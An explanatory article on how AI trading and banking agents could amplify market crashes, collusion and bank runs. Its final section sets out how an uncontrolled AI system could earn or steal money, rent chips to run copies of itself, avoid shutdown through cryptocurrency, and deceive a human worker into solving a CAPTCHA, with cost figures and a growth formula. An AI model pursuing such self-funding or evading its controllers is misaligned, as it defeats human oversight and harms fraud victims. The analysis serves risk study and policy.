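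That rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. By then the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover.

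The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had stopped trading because of the sudden price moves, and some of the remaining orders were placeholders that nobody expected to be filled. Shares in a few large companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the shares' prices minutes earlier. At its lowest, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most prices had recovered by 3 pm, and the Dow ended the day 3.2% lower.

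The cause is still disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, replied that the fund company's contracts were only about 1.3% of that day's volume. The company had also sold fewer than half of them before the price reached its low. In a 2017 study of the crash, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues found that the high-speed firms did not change how they traded when prices fell, so it is hard to say that they panicked. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Many economists doubt that his orders alone could have caused the crash.

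None of this required AI agents. An agent asked to sell the same contracts might have stopped when it noticed the price collapsing. But better judgement in each agent wouldn't prevent a shortage of buyers. The firms whose systems shut down were also being sensible, and they left the market with hardly any buyers because they protected themselves at the same moment.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

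On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Shares fell, and cryptocurrencies fell much further. Bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 to about $105,000, or 14%, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value.

Many cryptocurrency traders use contracts that let them bet on a price with a small deposit. When losses use up most of the deposit, the exchange's software closes the position, which is called liquidation. This works like a margin call, except that the trader usually gets no time to add money and the market also runs on nights and weekends. If the trader bet that the price would rise, liquidation means selling, which can lower the price and cause more liquidations.

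The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. This was the largest total on record, and it may be too low because some exchanges don't publish every liquidation. The total measures the size of the positions, not the money lost, so a trader who bets $100,000 with a deposit of $10,000 adds $100,000 to it but usually loses no more than the deposit.

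Some exchanges also closed winning positions because the losers' deposits could not cover what they owed. A trader who had bet against one coin to protect a holding in another could suddenly lose that protection and then have a reason to sell the holding too.

People disagree about how much one exchange, Binance, contributed to the crash. Its customers could use a stablecoin called USDe as their deposit, and Binance valued deposits at its own prices. When USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance, while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere, customers who had deposited it faced liquidation. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation but blamed the wider market, saying that most of the crash had happened before USDe fell. Some traders suspected a coordinated attack, but nobody has proved there was one.

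Bitcoin recovered to about $115,000 by the Monday but fell below $90,000 in November, so the recovery was weaker than in 2010. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% on the Friday because of the tariff threat and regained more than half of that loss on the Monday, and no bank failed.

Nobody has shown that language-model agents played a part in this crash either. Both precedents show that simple programs can produce the spiral without them, but not whether agents would make it more common or more severe.

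### Do language models herd?

Experiments suggest that language models often herd less than people do. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models take part in classic laboratory studies of herding for their paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. In a typical study, each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier participants did, and then decides whether to trade. Someone who ignores a good hint and copies the crowd is herding.

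The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than the people in the original studies. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI investment advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

The researchers also found an important exception. When they explicitly told the models to maximise profit, as a trading firm is likely to do, the models could be led to herd in cases where herding was profitable. Copying other traders can be rational because their trades reveal some of what they know. In other variations, the models showed some human biases, presumably learned from human-written text.

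The study's design leaves out one of the main worries about real markets, which is that agents running on the same model and reading the same news effectively have the same hint. When every participant has a different hint, relying on your own leads to varied trades. Agents with the same hint could all ignore the crowd, follow their own analysis and still sell together. So the study is good evidence about herding caused by copying, but much weaker evidence about herding caused by similar models reading similar data.

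In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira of the University of Florida had language-model agents trade in a simulated exchange that matched buyers with sellers and paid dividends. He gave the agents different roles, such as investors who look for cheap shares, traders who follow trends, and market makers. The simulation produced some patterns seen in real markets, including prices that moved towards the asset's value and, in some conditions, bubbles.

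The agents followed their assigned strategies consistently, even when this lost them money. This is reassuring if firms give their agents different strategies, since a trend-follower and a bargain-hunter will often trade in opposite directions. But Lopez-Lira warns that similar models given similar prompts could act alike, which is worrying if many firms write similar instructions. He created the variety in his market by writing different prompts, while variety in a real market would depend on thousands of firms that don't coordinate, many of which may copy whichever strategies worked last year.

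Language models may also misjudge how serious an event is. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that he and his colleagues had tested models on seven thinly disguised market crises, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares after 2022. The models tended to overreact to trivial events and to assume that real crises would work themselves out. He attributes this to their training on human writing, because people predict badly at turning points. An agent that underreacts to a crisis won't add to panic selling, but it may hold positions bought with borrowed money until a lender forces it to sell.

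The kind of AI also matters. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and Q-learning programs decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Many withdrawals at once can cause a market spiral because the fund must sell assets to repay investors. Q-learning is a much simpler method in which a program tries different actions, tracks how well each one does, and increasingly picks the best. When the fund's investments might default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile. The language models understood the situation better, but their beliefs differed, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. Differing beliefs make simultaneous selling less likely, but they also make it harder for a regulator to predict what a crowd of agents will do.

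*Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The Innovation Hub of BIS, which serves central banks, launched the project on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, what happens under stress, and whether changes to the agents or their rules can reduce herding. BIS plans a report on how the agents behave, but no results were public by late November, when Business Quarter described the work as still under way.

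Running the same market with both kinds of manager should help show whether language models herd more than existing software, though it won't directly show whether they herd more than people. The result may depend on how many different models and prompts the researchers use, as it did for Lopez-Lira.

### Collusion without communication

Agents could also harm a market by learning not to compete. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using Q-learning programs rather than language models as traders. Each program had some information about an asset's value and could trade on it aggressively or cautiously. Aggressive trading earns more at first, but it moves the price, which reveals the information and leaves less profit for everyone.

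The programs learned to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than they would have in a competitive market. They could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. This happened in two ways. In markets with little random trading, the programs learned a kind of threat. If the price moved as though a rival had traded too aggressively, the others traded aggressively too for a while, which wiped out the gain from cheating. In markets with a lot of random trading, they colluded through a flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A program that tried an aggressive trade and lost money through bad luck would avoid that trade from then on, even if it was profitable on average. Since all the programs had this flaw, they all became too cautious.

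The finance professor Thierry Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel about a related experiment at HEC Paris, in which self-learning programs set the price of an asset. The programs usually stopped learning before reaching the most competitive price. Foucault and his colleagues found the programs' behavior easy to describe but very hard to predict or explain. A regulator who changes a market rule would have the same difficulty.

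Collusion of this kind mostly overcharges other investors, so it threatens stability less directly than herding does, but it could still make a crash worse. If prices contain less information, they can be further from an asset's real value and have further to fall. And if a few market makers' programs have learned to quote poor prices, the market has less liquidity even before a crash starts. Neither experiment included margin calls or a crash, so any estimate of how much this would matter in a crisis is a guess. Language models may collude more easily than Q-learning programs because their training data describes cartels, or less easily because their developers train them to obey the law.

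In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. A trading firm can gain from large price swings, so a program rewarded only for profit has an incentive to cause them. A small fund, such as one with 0.1% of a market, would struggle to start a crash unless it found other funds close to a margin call.

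### What Breeden and Hall argue

Two members of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee have made most of the public case for concern. One is Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, whose speech *Agents of change* (29 June 2026) concentrates on herding. She accepts that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thinks this could change quickly. If it does, she says, agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could make price swings larger in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set.

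She therefore argues that checking each firm's models separately is no longer enough, and that authorities must be able to observe and contain what all the agents do together. This is her strongest point. In the example of the 50 funds, a supervisor who examined any single agent would find a reasonable decision to sell after bad news, and would see the danger only by adding up all the orders. Her concern about drifting objectives is a separate problem, since agents whose objectives haven't changed can still start a spiral.

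Parliament's Treasury Committee had already asked for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied that the Bank was working on simulations to learn when trading agents herd, and on whether the agents' objectives could take account of public policy. In June, Breeden returned to the idea of public policy objectives and also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. It is unclear why a firm would choose an agent with such objectives. If the agent holds back from selling in a crash, its owner bears the loss while everyone else benefits, so regulators would probably have to require these objectives.

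In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, put more weight on unpredictability and collusion. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he compared trading models with two well-known examples from AI research. In the first, a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. A trading model might similarly fail badly on data that looks normal to a person. The second is an imaginary AI that pursues the single goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. A trading model told only to maximise profit might likewise learn to collude or destabilise the market.

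Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk at present from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The threat to liquidity has the clearest precedent, because when market makers withdrew in 2010, they did at least as much damage as the original sale. The concern about collusion rests mostly on experiments with simpler programs.

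### Could agents make prices steadier?

Agents could also prevent crashes. When a share's price falls too far, the share is a bargain, and an agent that can read a company's accounts in seconds may recognise this sooner than a person would. In the 2010 crash, many human traders stayed out of the market because they didn't know whether the prices were real. A few well-informed agents with cash could have limited the fall by buying.

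Foucault gave the Atlanta Fed panel a more general version of this argument. AI makes financial information cheaper to produce, so investors can learn more about companies and prices should reflect more information. Prices closer to real values leave less room for a sudden correction. Kedrosky's example of how fast mispricing can disappear comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Bettors paid too much for the chance that a politician would say a particular word, and anyone could profit by betting against every listed word. Traders now use AI to write new programs continuously, and such opportunities disappear almost as soon as they emerge.

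But Foucault also gave reasons why better tools might lead to worse information. Programs that study other people's trades can profit from those people's research, which leaves less reward for doing it. Trading quickly on rough information can also make slower, more careful research less profitable. In a study of US share analysts, he and his colleagues found that short-term profit forecasts had improved while forecasts for two or more years ahead had become worse. They connect this with new kinds of data that mostly help predict the near future. If agents speed up that trend, prices could reflect next quarter's profits very accurately but those of the next five years badly, and many investors might discover the mistake at the same time.

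Agents also need money and permission to buy in a falling market. Even if they identify a share as cheap, they may be unable to buy it because their owners have told them to reduce risk when prices swing, or because they have already borrowed as much as they can. The agents most likely to steady a market are those with different instructions, their own research and no debt. Firms have reasons to want different instructions and their own research, since it is hard to profit from a trade that everyone else is making. Avoiding debt is harder, because borrowing usually raises profits in years without a crash.

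### When does a crash become a crisis?

The flash crash briefly removed hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of US shares, but it did little lasting harm to the economy. A pension fund that held its shares all day lost about 3%, and it would have lost some of that even without the crash. People who sold near the bottom lost more, but most of that money went to other investors. A crash becomes systemic only if it stops somebody from lending, paying or borrowing.

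The UK came much closer in September 2022, in the market for government bonds. After the government announced large tax cuts, bond prices fell sharply. Many pension schemes had invested through funds that borrowed against these bonds, and the funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for collateral, which lowered prices further. The spiral lasted for days, until the Bank of England stopped it by promising to buy bonds. It eventually bought £19.3 billion of them. Government bonds matter more than most assets because banks and funds use them as collateral for loans and their prices help set mortgage rates.

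Similar trades by people remain a danger in these markets. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often borrow heavily, were following similar strategies in many countries' government bonds. Their selling apparently helped push down the price of French government debt. The effect on UK bonds was limited, but the Bank warned that in a severe crisis such sales could pass losses back to the banks that lend to the funds. If agents managed the same positions, bought with borrowed money, using even more similar strategies, they would add to this existing weakness.

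The banks' losses depend on how much the funds have borrowed and how long prices stay down. A bank that lent $80 million against $100 million of shares is covered until the price has fallen by 20%. If the price falls by 30% and stays there, the shares are worth $70 million, and the bank loses $10 million if the fund can't pay. If the price recovers within five minutes, the bank loses nothing unless its software has already sold the shares at the bottom.

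## Could agents cause faster bank runs?

A bank can fail if enough customers ask for their money at the same time, even if all its borrowers repay and nobody steals from it. Such a run took days in 2008 and hours in 2023. It might take minutes if AI agents managed a large share of deposits.

### Why a sound bank can run out of cash

Suppose a small bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It holds $15,000 in cash and $90,000 in loans that borrowers will repay in full over ten years. The bank is solvent, because it owns $105,000 and owes $100,000. But depositors can withdraw whenever they like, and the bank can't make borrowers repay early. If more than 15 depositors want their money this week, the bank has to sell loans. A buyer has no time to check the borrowers and knows the bank is desperate, so it may pay only 85 cents on the dollar.

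At that price the loans bring in $76,500, so the bank has $91,500 including its cash. The first 91 depositors in the queue get their $1,000, the next gets $500 and the last eight get nothing. Anyone who expects a run therefore gains by withdrawing before the others, even if they know that the loans are good. If nobody expects a run, all the depositors do better by keeping their money in the bank and earning interest.

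The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in a 1983 paper. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, and their model doesn't predict which one will happen. That depends on what depositors expect of one another, so a false rumour can be as destructive as real losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its customers were also spending their savings faster than they could raise new money, so the bank needed cash.

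On Wednesday 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion. Many of them had the same venture-capital backers, and some of those backers had told them to withdraw their money. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but couldn't transfer enough collateral in time, and it ended the day overdrawn by nearly $1 billion.

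According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, SVB's management expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but California's banking regulator closed the bank that day. Added to the $42 billion customers had withdrawn by the end of Thursday, this would have brought the total to $142 billion, or about 82% of the $173 billion in deposits SVB held at the end of 2022.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank took hours, while runs in the 2008 financial crisis took days, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail in that crisis, lost $16.7 billion of deposits in about ten days.

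SVB is an imperfect example of a sound bank brought down by fear. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement", and the losses on bonds the bank hadn't yet sold were nearly as large as its capital. But the run made things worse. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, calculated Diamond and Dybvig's two outcomes using SVB's figures. If only the 24% of depositors who needed their money had left early, the others would eventually have received about $1.11 for each dollar. If everyone had left and the bank had sold its less liquid assets at 85 cents on the dollar, depositors would have received 93 cents on average. The 85 cents is an assumption, and the comparison also assumes that the bonds would have paid out in full at maturity.

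Fear also spread to other banks. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, Good Morning America reported. Rajan and Ruaño cite Marco Cipriani and colleagues, who used payments data to identify run-like withdrawals at 22 banks, driven by a small number of large depositors. Eleven big banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, one of the weakened banks, but it still failed on 1 May.

### What Barr fears

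Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, who wrote the Fed's review of SVB, returned to the subject of bank runs in a speech in Milan in November 2026, giving his own views rather than the Fed's. According to Infobae, he argued that customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, whereas an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. CNA reports that he was worried about legitimate agents as well as faulty or unauthorised ones.

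No bank run is known to have involved AI agents, so any claim that they would make runs faster is a forecast. Some of that speed wouldn't require agents. A simple script can compare two interest rates and move money when the gap exceeds half a percentage point, and companies already use software to move spare cash between accounts every day. An agent can also read a bank's financial statements, a news report or a post from someone worried about the bank, and act on what it finds without a rule written in advance.

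Barr was talking about ordinary retail customers, but large depositors drove the runs of 2023. One company's agent with $1 billion to move can withdraw as much as the agents of 100,000 households with $10,000 each. If the next run resembles the 2023 runs, the main risk would come from agents that manage company cash.

### Better rates and panics

Barr's two triggers, a better rate elsewhere and a sign of trouble, cause different kinds of damage. Most people don't move their savings even when another bank pays more. In *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% to 15% of US depositors open a new account each year. More accounts close because the depositor moved house or died than because the depositor wanted a better rate. Egan and colleagues estimate that this inertia provides 57% of the value the average bank gets from its deposit business,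 and it made banks significantly less likely to default during the turmoil of 2023.

An agent that checks rates every morning would end the inertia. Say a bank pays 1% on $100 billion of deposits, and agents manage $20 billion of that. To keep the $20 billion, the bank has to pay 3.5% on it, an extra $500 million a year. If the bank was earning $1 billion a year, it loses half its profit, but it has months to cut costs or charge more for loans. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, a July 2026 piece from a consultancy that advises banks, argues that the friction keeping deposits in place is already starting to weaken.

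In a panic, a bank may run out of cash within hours. Offering a higher interest rate can keep customers who are shopping around, but it won't stop frightened ones from leaving and may even make the bank look desperate.

A slow loss of low-interest deposits can turn into a run, because the bank may have to sell bonds at a loss, and that loss may frighten its remaining customers. This is roughly what happened in SVB's last week. Agents could also drain a bank quickly without a slow loss or any fear about the bank. If a rival raises its rate and thousands of agents move their users' deposits within five minutes, a healthy bank loses cash as quickly as it would in a panic.

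### How much would have to leave?

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in ready cash. If agents manage 20% of the deposits and move 80% of that money within ten minutes, they withdraw $16 billion. If they withdraw it at a steady pace, the bank runs out of cash after about nine minutes and 20 seconds.

money leaving = deposits × agents' share × portion they move

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

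| Change | Money leaving | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | −$1 billion |
| Agents manage 10% of deposits | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Agents manage 40% of deposits | $32 billion | −$17 billion |
| Agents move 40% of their money | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Agents move all of their money | $20 billion | −$5 billion |
| The bank holds $10 billion in cash | $16 billion | −$6 billion |
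| The bank holds $30 billion in cash | $16 billion | $14 billion |
| People also withdraw 5% of the other $80 billion | $20 billion | −$5 billion |

The agents' share of deposits matters most because it could grow from almost nothing to most of the deposits. Doubling the portion they move has the same effect as doubling their share, but that portion can't exceed 100%, which would add only $4 billion to the withdrawals in the first example. If agents manage less than 15% of this bank's deposits, they can't exhaust its cash on their own, even by moving everything at once. Nobody has published the real share, but it is probably far below 15% at most banks today, since few firms let agents make payments and several large US banks restrict outside agents.

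The same $16 billion leaves whether the run takes ten minutes or a day, so the formula doesn't include speed. But speed determines whether the bank can find more cash in time. The missing $1 billion is a small sum for a solvent bank of this size, and some of the banks that received the $16 billion might lend it back by the afternoon. Within ten minutes, though, the bank can use only funding it has arranged beforehand.

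### Simulated depositors

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, test how language models behave as depositors by simulating a bank with 15 of them. The bank's cash, other assets and promised interest are in almost the same proportions as in Rajan and Ruaño's figures for SVB. In each of up to 12 rounds, every depositor gives a probability that it will withdraw, and software uses that probability to draw the decision at random. The bank pays out at most 25% of the original deposits per round.

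The bank failed in 77% of the trials, even though it would have paid all the depositors in full if they had stayed. It failed in all five trials with each of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash as the depositors, but survived all five with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The experiment's design makes it fairly easy for the bank to fail. A depositor who reports a 10% chance of leaving in every round has a 72% chance of being gone after 12 rounds, and the bank becomes insolvent once about nine of the 15 have left, so mild, constant caution could be enough to cause a failure. But the depositors did react to withdrawals, and their average reported chance of leaving rose towards 53% as the bank lost money. The models were also prompted to simulate a depositor and reminded that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. The test therefore partly measures how models portray a nervous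 customer, and an agent looking after its owner's savings might act differently.

Fu and colleagues also let the depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. This cut the failure rate to 26%, mainly because early pledges reassured the others. Savings accounts with a notice period work similarly, and a bank could require them for money that agents manage.

Rajan and Ruaño used an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, to imitate human depositors at three banks based on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank. The depositors could read one another's posts. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, compared with 34.5% for insured depositors. These rates probably include requests that the banks never paid, since only 30% of the simulated SVB's deposits had left when it failed.

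The researchers then examined how panic spread from SVB to First Republic. When news about SVB could spill over but the two banks shared no customers, First Republic failed in only 5% of simulations. It failed in 20% with shared customers alone, 65% when those customers could also talk to other depositors, and 85% with all three channels open. A popular agent service could connect banks in a similar way if it reads about trouble at one bank while managing accounts at several others.

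### Stablecoin runs

BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* points out that Barr didn't mention cryptocurrency. Stablecoins can suffer runs too, because a holder who doubts the issuer's reserves has a reason to cash out before other holders do.

This happened to USDC the week SVB failed. Circle, its issuer, kept part of its reserves at SVB and on Thursday ordered the bank to send them elsewhere. SVB closed before processing the transfers. Late on Friday, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was stuck there. Banks were shut for the weekend, so Circle's customers couldn't redeem tokens for dollars in the usual way. Holders who wanted dollars had to sell their tokens to someone else, and on Saturday the price fell to about 87 cents.

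Losing the whole $3.3 billion would still have left Circle with about 92 cents for each token. The price fell below that, so sellers were accepting an extra loss to get out early, not only reacting to the likely loss. They had some reason to do so, because if Circle had kept redeeming at a full dollar, holders who redeemed the first $36.7 billion would have lost nothing and the rest would have lost everything. On Sunday the US government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, and by Monday USDC was close to a dollar again.

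Stablecoins trade on nights and weekends, so agents could sell them when the issuer can't pay anyone. Agents could also steady the price by buying. An agent that worked out the 92-cent figure on Saturday and bought at 87 cents would have made about 15% by Monday. For now, agents' stablecoin balances are probably too small to have much effect. BTC-ECHO cites a count of more than 138 million AI-initiated payments through x402, but most were tiny.

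Agents may come to hold larger balances. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank for AI agents that runs on smart contracts and, like ordinary banks, keeps only part of its deposits in reserve. The paper acknowledges that this exposes the bank to runs, and that a public ledger can make them faster because everyone can watch the reserves shrink. It predicts that the problem will be worse when the depositors are automated.

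### What could slow or stop a run

Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to panic. In the United States it covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership. If insurance covers 60% of the $20 billion that agents manage in the example, and that money stays in the bank, withdrawing the other $8 billion can't exhaust the bank's cash. Agents could make runs less likely by splitting a company's $1 million among four banks so that insurance covers all of it. But companies with hundreds of millions can't easily do this, and an insured customer's agent may still move the money for a better rate.

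Transfer limits work well against household agents. Suppose the $16 billion belongs to 320,000 customers who each want to move $50,000. With a limit of $5,000 a day, only $1.6 billion can leave each day, so a run that would have taken ten minutes takes ten days. But companies need much higher limits to pay wages and suppliers. At FedNow's maximum of $10 million per payment, 1,600 payments would move the whole sum. A bank that suddenly lowers its limits during a panic may also confirm people's fears.

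Limited payment hours helped in 2023, because most of the $142 billion that customers tried to withdraw from SVB could not leave the bank overnight between Thursday and Friday. Regulators prefer to close a failing bank on a Friday and reopen it under new management on Monday. Instant payments run through the weekend, which weakens this protection at any bank that lets customers send large sums that way.

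A central bank is the strongest defence for a solvent bank because it can supply the missing cash. The Federal Reserve lends against collateral such as loans and bonds, and it lets healthy banks overdraw their accounts for a few hours during the day. If the bank in the example had already pledged $30 billion of loans and could borrow 70% of their value, it would have $36 billion available, enough even if agents managed 40% of the deposits. But the bank has to pledge the collateral in advance, because little can be done once a run has begun, as SVB's failed attempt on the Thursday shows. Borrowing also can't rescue a bank that owes more than it owns.

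The last defence would be the agents' own judgement, if they could recognise a false rumour. There is some evidence that they would leave deposits in place. According to Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, the language models in the *Ex Machina* experiment on mutual funds never withdrew when the fund was clearly strong. The researchers think their framework extends to runs on banks and stablecoins, but they didn't test rumours. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a Stanford working paper, does show simulated depositors a viral panic post and varies the bank's reply, but those depositors represent people rather than AI agents.

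An agent may also have good reason to withdraw money from a bank when it is almost certain that a rumour is false. Suppose a company has $1 million of uninsured money at a bank and would lose 7% of it in a run, as in the SVB calculation. If the chance of a run is one in 1,000, leaving the money there costs $70 on average. Moving it isn't worthwhile for a finance manager who would need $500 worth of time, but it is for an agent that can do it for $1, unless withdrawing has other costs, such as losing a loan from the same bank. Each agent that withdraws then makes a run more likely for the rest.

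The models in Anand and colleagues' study were hardest to predict when the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly doomed. SVB had large losses on bonds it hadn't yet sold, so it was probably in that position on the Wednesday before it failed.

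## Would money make an uncontrolled AI system harder to stop?

In a bank run or a market crash, each AI agent has an owner who could switch it off. Stopping an AI system that has escaped its owner's control is harder, because someone has to find it and cut off whatever keeps it running. Money could make this harder still, because a system that can pay for its own computers no longer needs to run on its developer's computers.

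Money is what AI researchers call an instrumental goal, something worth having because it helps with almost any other goal. An agent trying to cure a disease or promote a film can do more with $10,000 than without it. Marino and Juels argue that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals or using means that its developers or users did not intend, could seek cryptocurrency for this reason. Developers may specify an objective badly, so that raising money becomes a shortcut to meeting it as written but not as intended. Training may also leave the model with an objective that nobody chose, which money would help it pursue.

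Even if money would be useful to a system, the system may not seek it. An agent with ten minutes to order a pump, for example, gains nothing from starting a business first. Seeking money makes more sense for a system with an open-ended goal, a long time to pursue it and the ability to plan that far ahead.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton writes that an agent could use money, for example, to hire people for tasks it can't do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising that changes how people see AI. In 2023 GPT-4 got a worker on the site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

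### From money to continued operation

Money can't run a model or hurt anyone by itself. Each step from funds to wider harm also requires something else.

| Step | What the system needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model to run | Its own weights, an open-weight model, or an account with an AI company | The developer protects the weights, or the company closes the account |
| Get money | Paid work, or a successful fraud or theft | Customers stop paying, or banks block the payments |
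| Spend it | An account or wallet, and sellers who accept its money | Identity checks, or an issuer that freezes the funds |
| Keep running | Working software, and enough income to pay the bills | The computer's owner switches it off |
| Cause wider harm | A dangerous ability, and a goal or instruction that leads to its use | The targets' defences |

A model can't run without its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. An agent that runs on one of these models stops when the company cuts off its access, even if its wallet holds $1 million. To continue, it would have to steal the weights or switch to another model. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a system built on one mainly has to pay for computing.

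METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. Its researchers found many ways in which even fairly weak agents might earn enough money to buy more hardware, which they had first thought might be difficult. For example, if agents carried out 5% of business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager, they would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

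In that example, stealing even $200 million a year at $8,000 per fake invoice would take 25,000 successful frauds, or about 68 a day. Each would need an account that can receive the money and pass it on before a bank intervenes.

### What a modest budget buys

Keeping one small system running is cheap. In a 2026 experiment, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and demand, so the table shows how long a given sum would keep one chip running at three assumed prices.

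| Budget | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 42 days | 21 days | 10 days |
| $10,000 | 14 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| $50,000 | 5.7 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |

So the $50,000 that Lobstar Wilde's owner put in its wallet could have paid for one chip for years. But a model that fits on one chip is much weaker than the leading ones. If a better model needed eight chips, running it for a 30-day month would cost $11,520 at $2 an hour per chip, and the $50,000 would last a little over four months.

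At the same price, the $1.5 billion that hackers stole from Bybit would be enough to rent about 85,000 chips for a year. But few companies have that many to rent, and they would question a stranger who asked for them, so large sums are harder to turn into computing than small ones.

One chip at $2 an hour costs $1,440 a month. A system that spent all its earnings on running more copies of itself would grow or shrink according to a simple rule:

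copies next month = copies this month × (earnings per copy ÷ cost per copy)

If each copy earns twice its running cost every month and the system spends all its income on running copies, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten months. If each earns 10% more than it costs, the number of copies doubles in just over seven months, and if each earns 10% less, the number falls by a tenth every month. Real growth would slow as the copies competed for the same customers or victims and more people noticed them.

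The rule also means that people can stop the system from growing by keeping its average earnings below its average costs, without blocking every payment. But savings weaken this defence, because a single copy with $10,000 could keep running for more than five years while falling $144 short each month.

### Marino and Juels's case against cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels think that cryptocurrency and smart contracts would make an uncontrolled agent much harder to stop. They base this on four properties of blockchains:

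- Sovereignty: no bank or government sits in the middle of a payment, so none can halt it or close the account.
- Immutability: completed transfers and most smart contracts are permanent.
- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses, not the names of the people or agents behind them.
- Trustless exchange: a smart contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can deal with each other without trust.

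They argue that combining these properties with agents creates three new "vectors", or routes, of harm: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, paying early investors with later investors' money.

Autonomy means that nobody can easily stop the agent from using the blockchain or undo what it has done. The agent's smart contract could keep taking victims' money even after someone shut the agent down. An agent that was still running could spend that money on something worse. Some developers also run agents on networks of independent computers, so no single company could switch them off.

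Because the contract is anonymous, victims and police may be unable to tell which agent wrote it, or whether an agent wrote it at all. Officials would then struggle to count such schemes and decide how strongly to respond. An agent could also raise money through ordinary trading, which would look harmless until the agent spent the profits on an attack.

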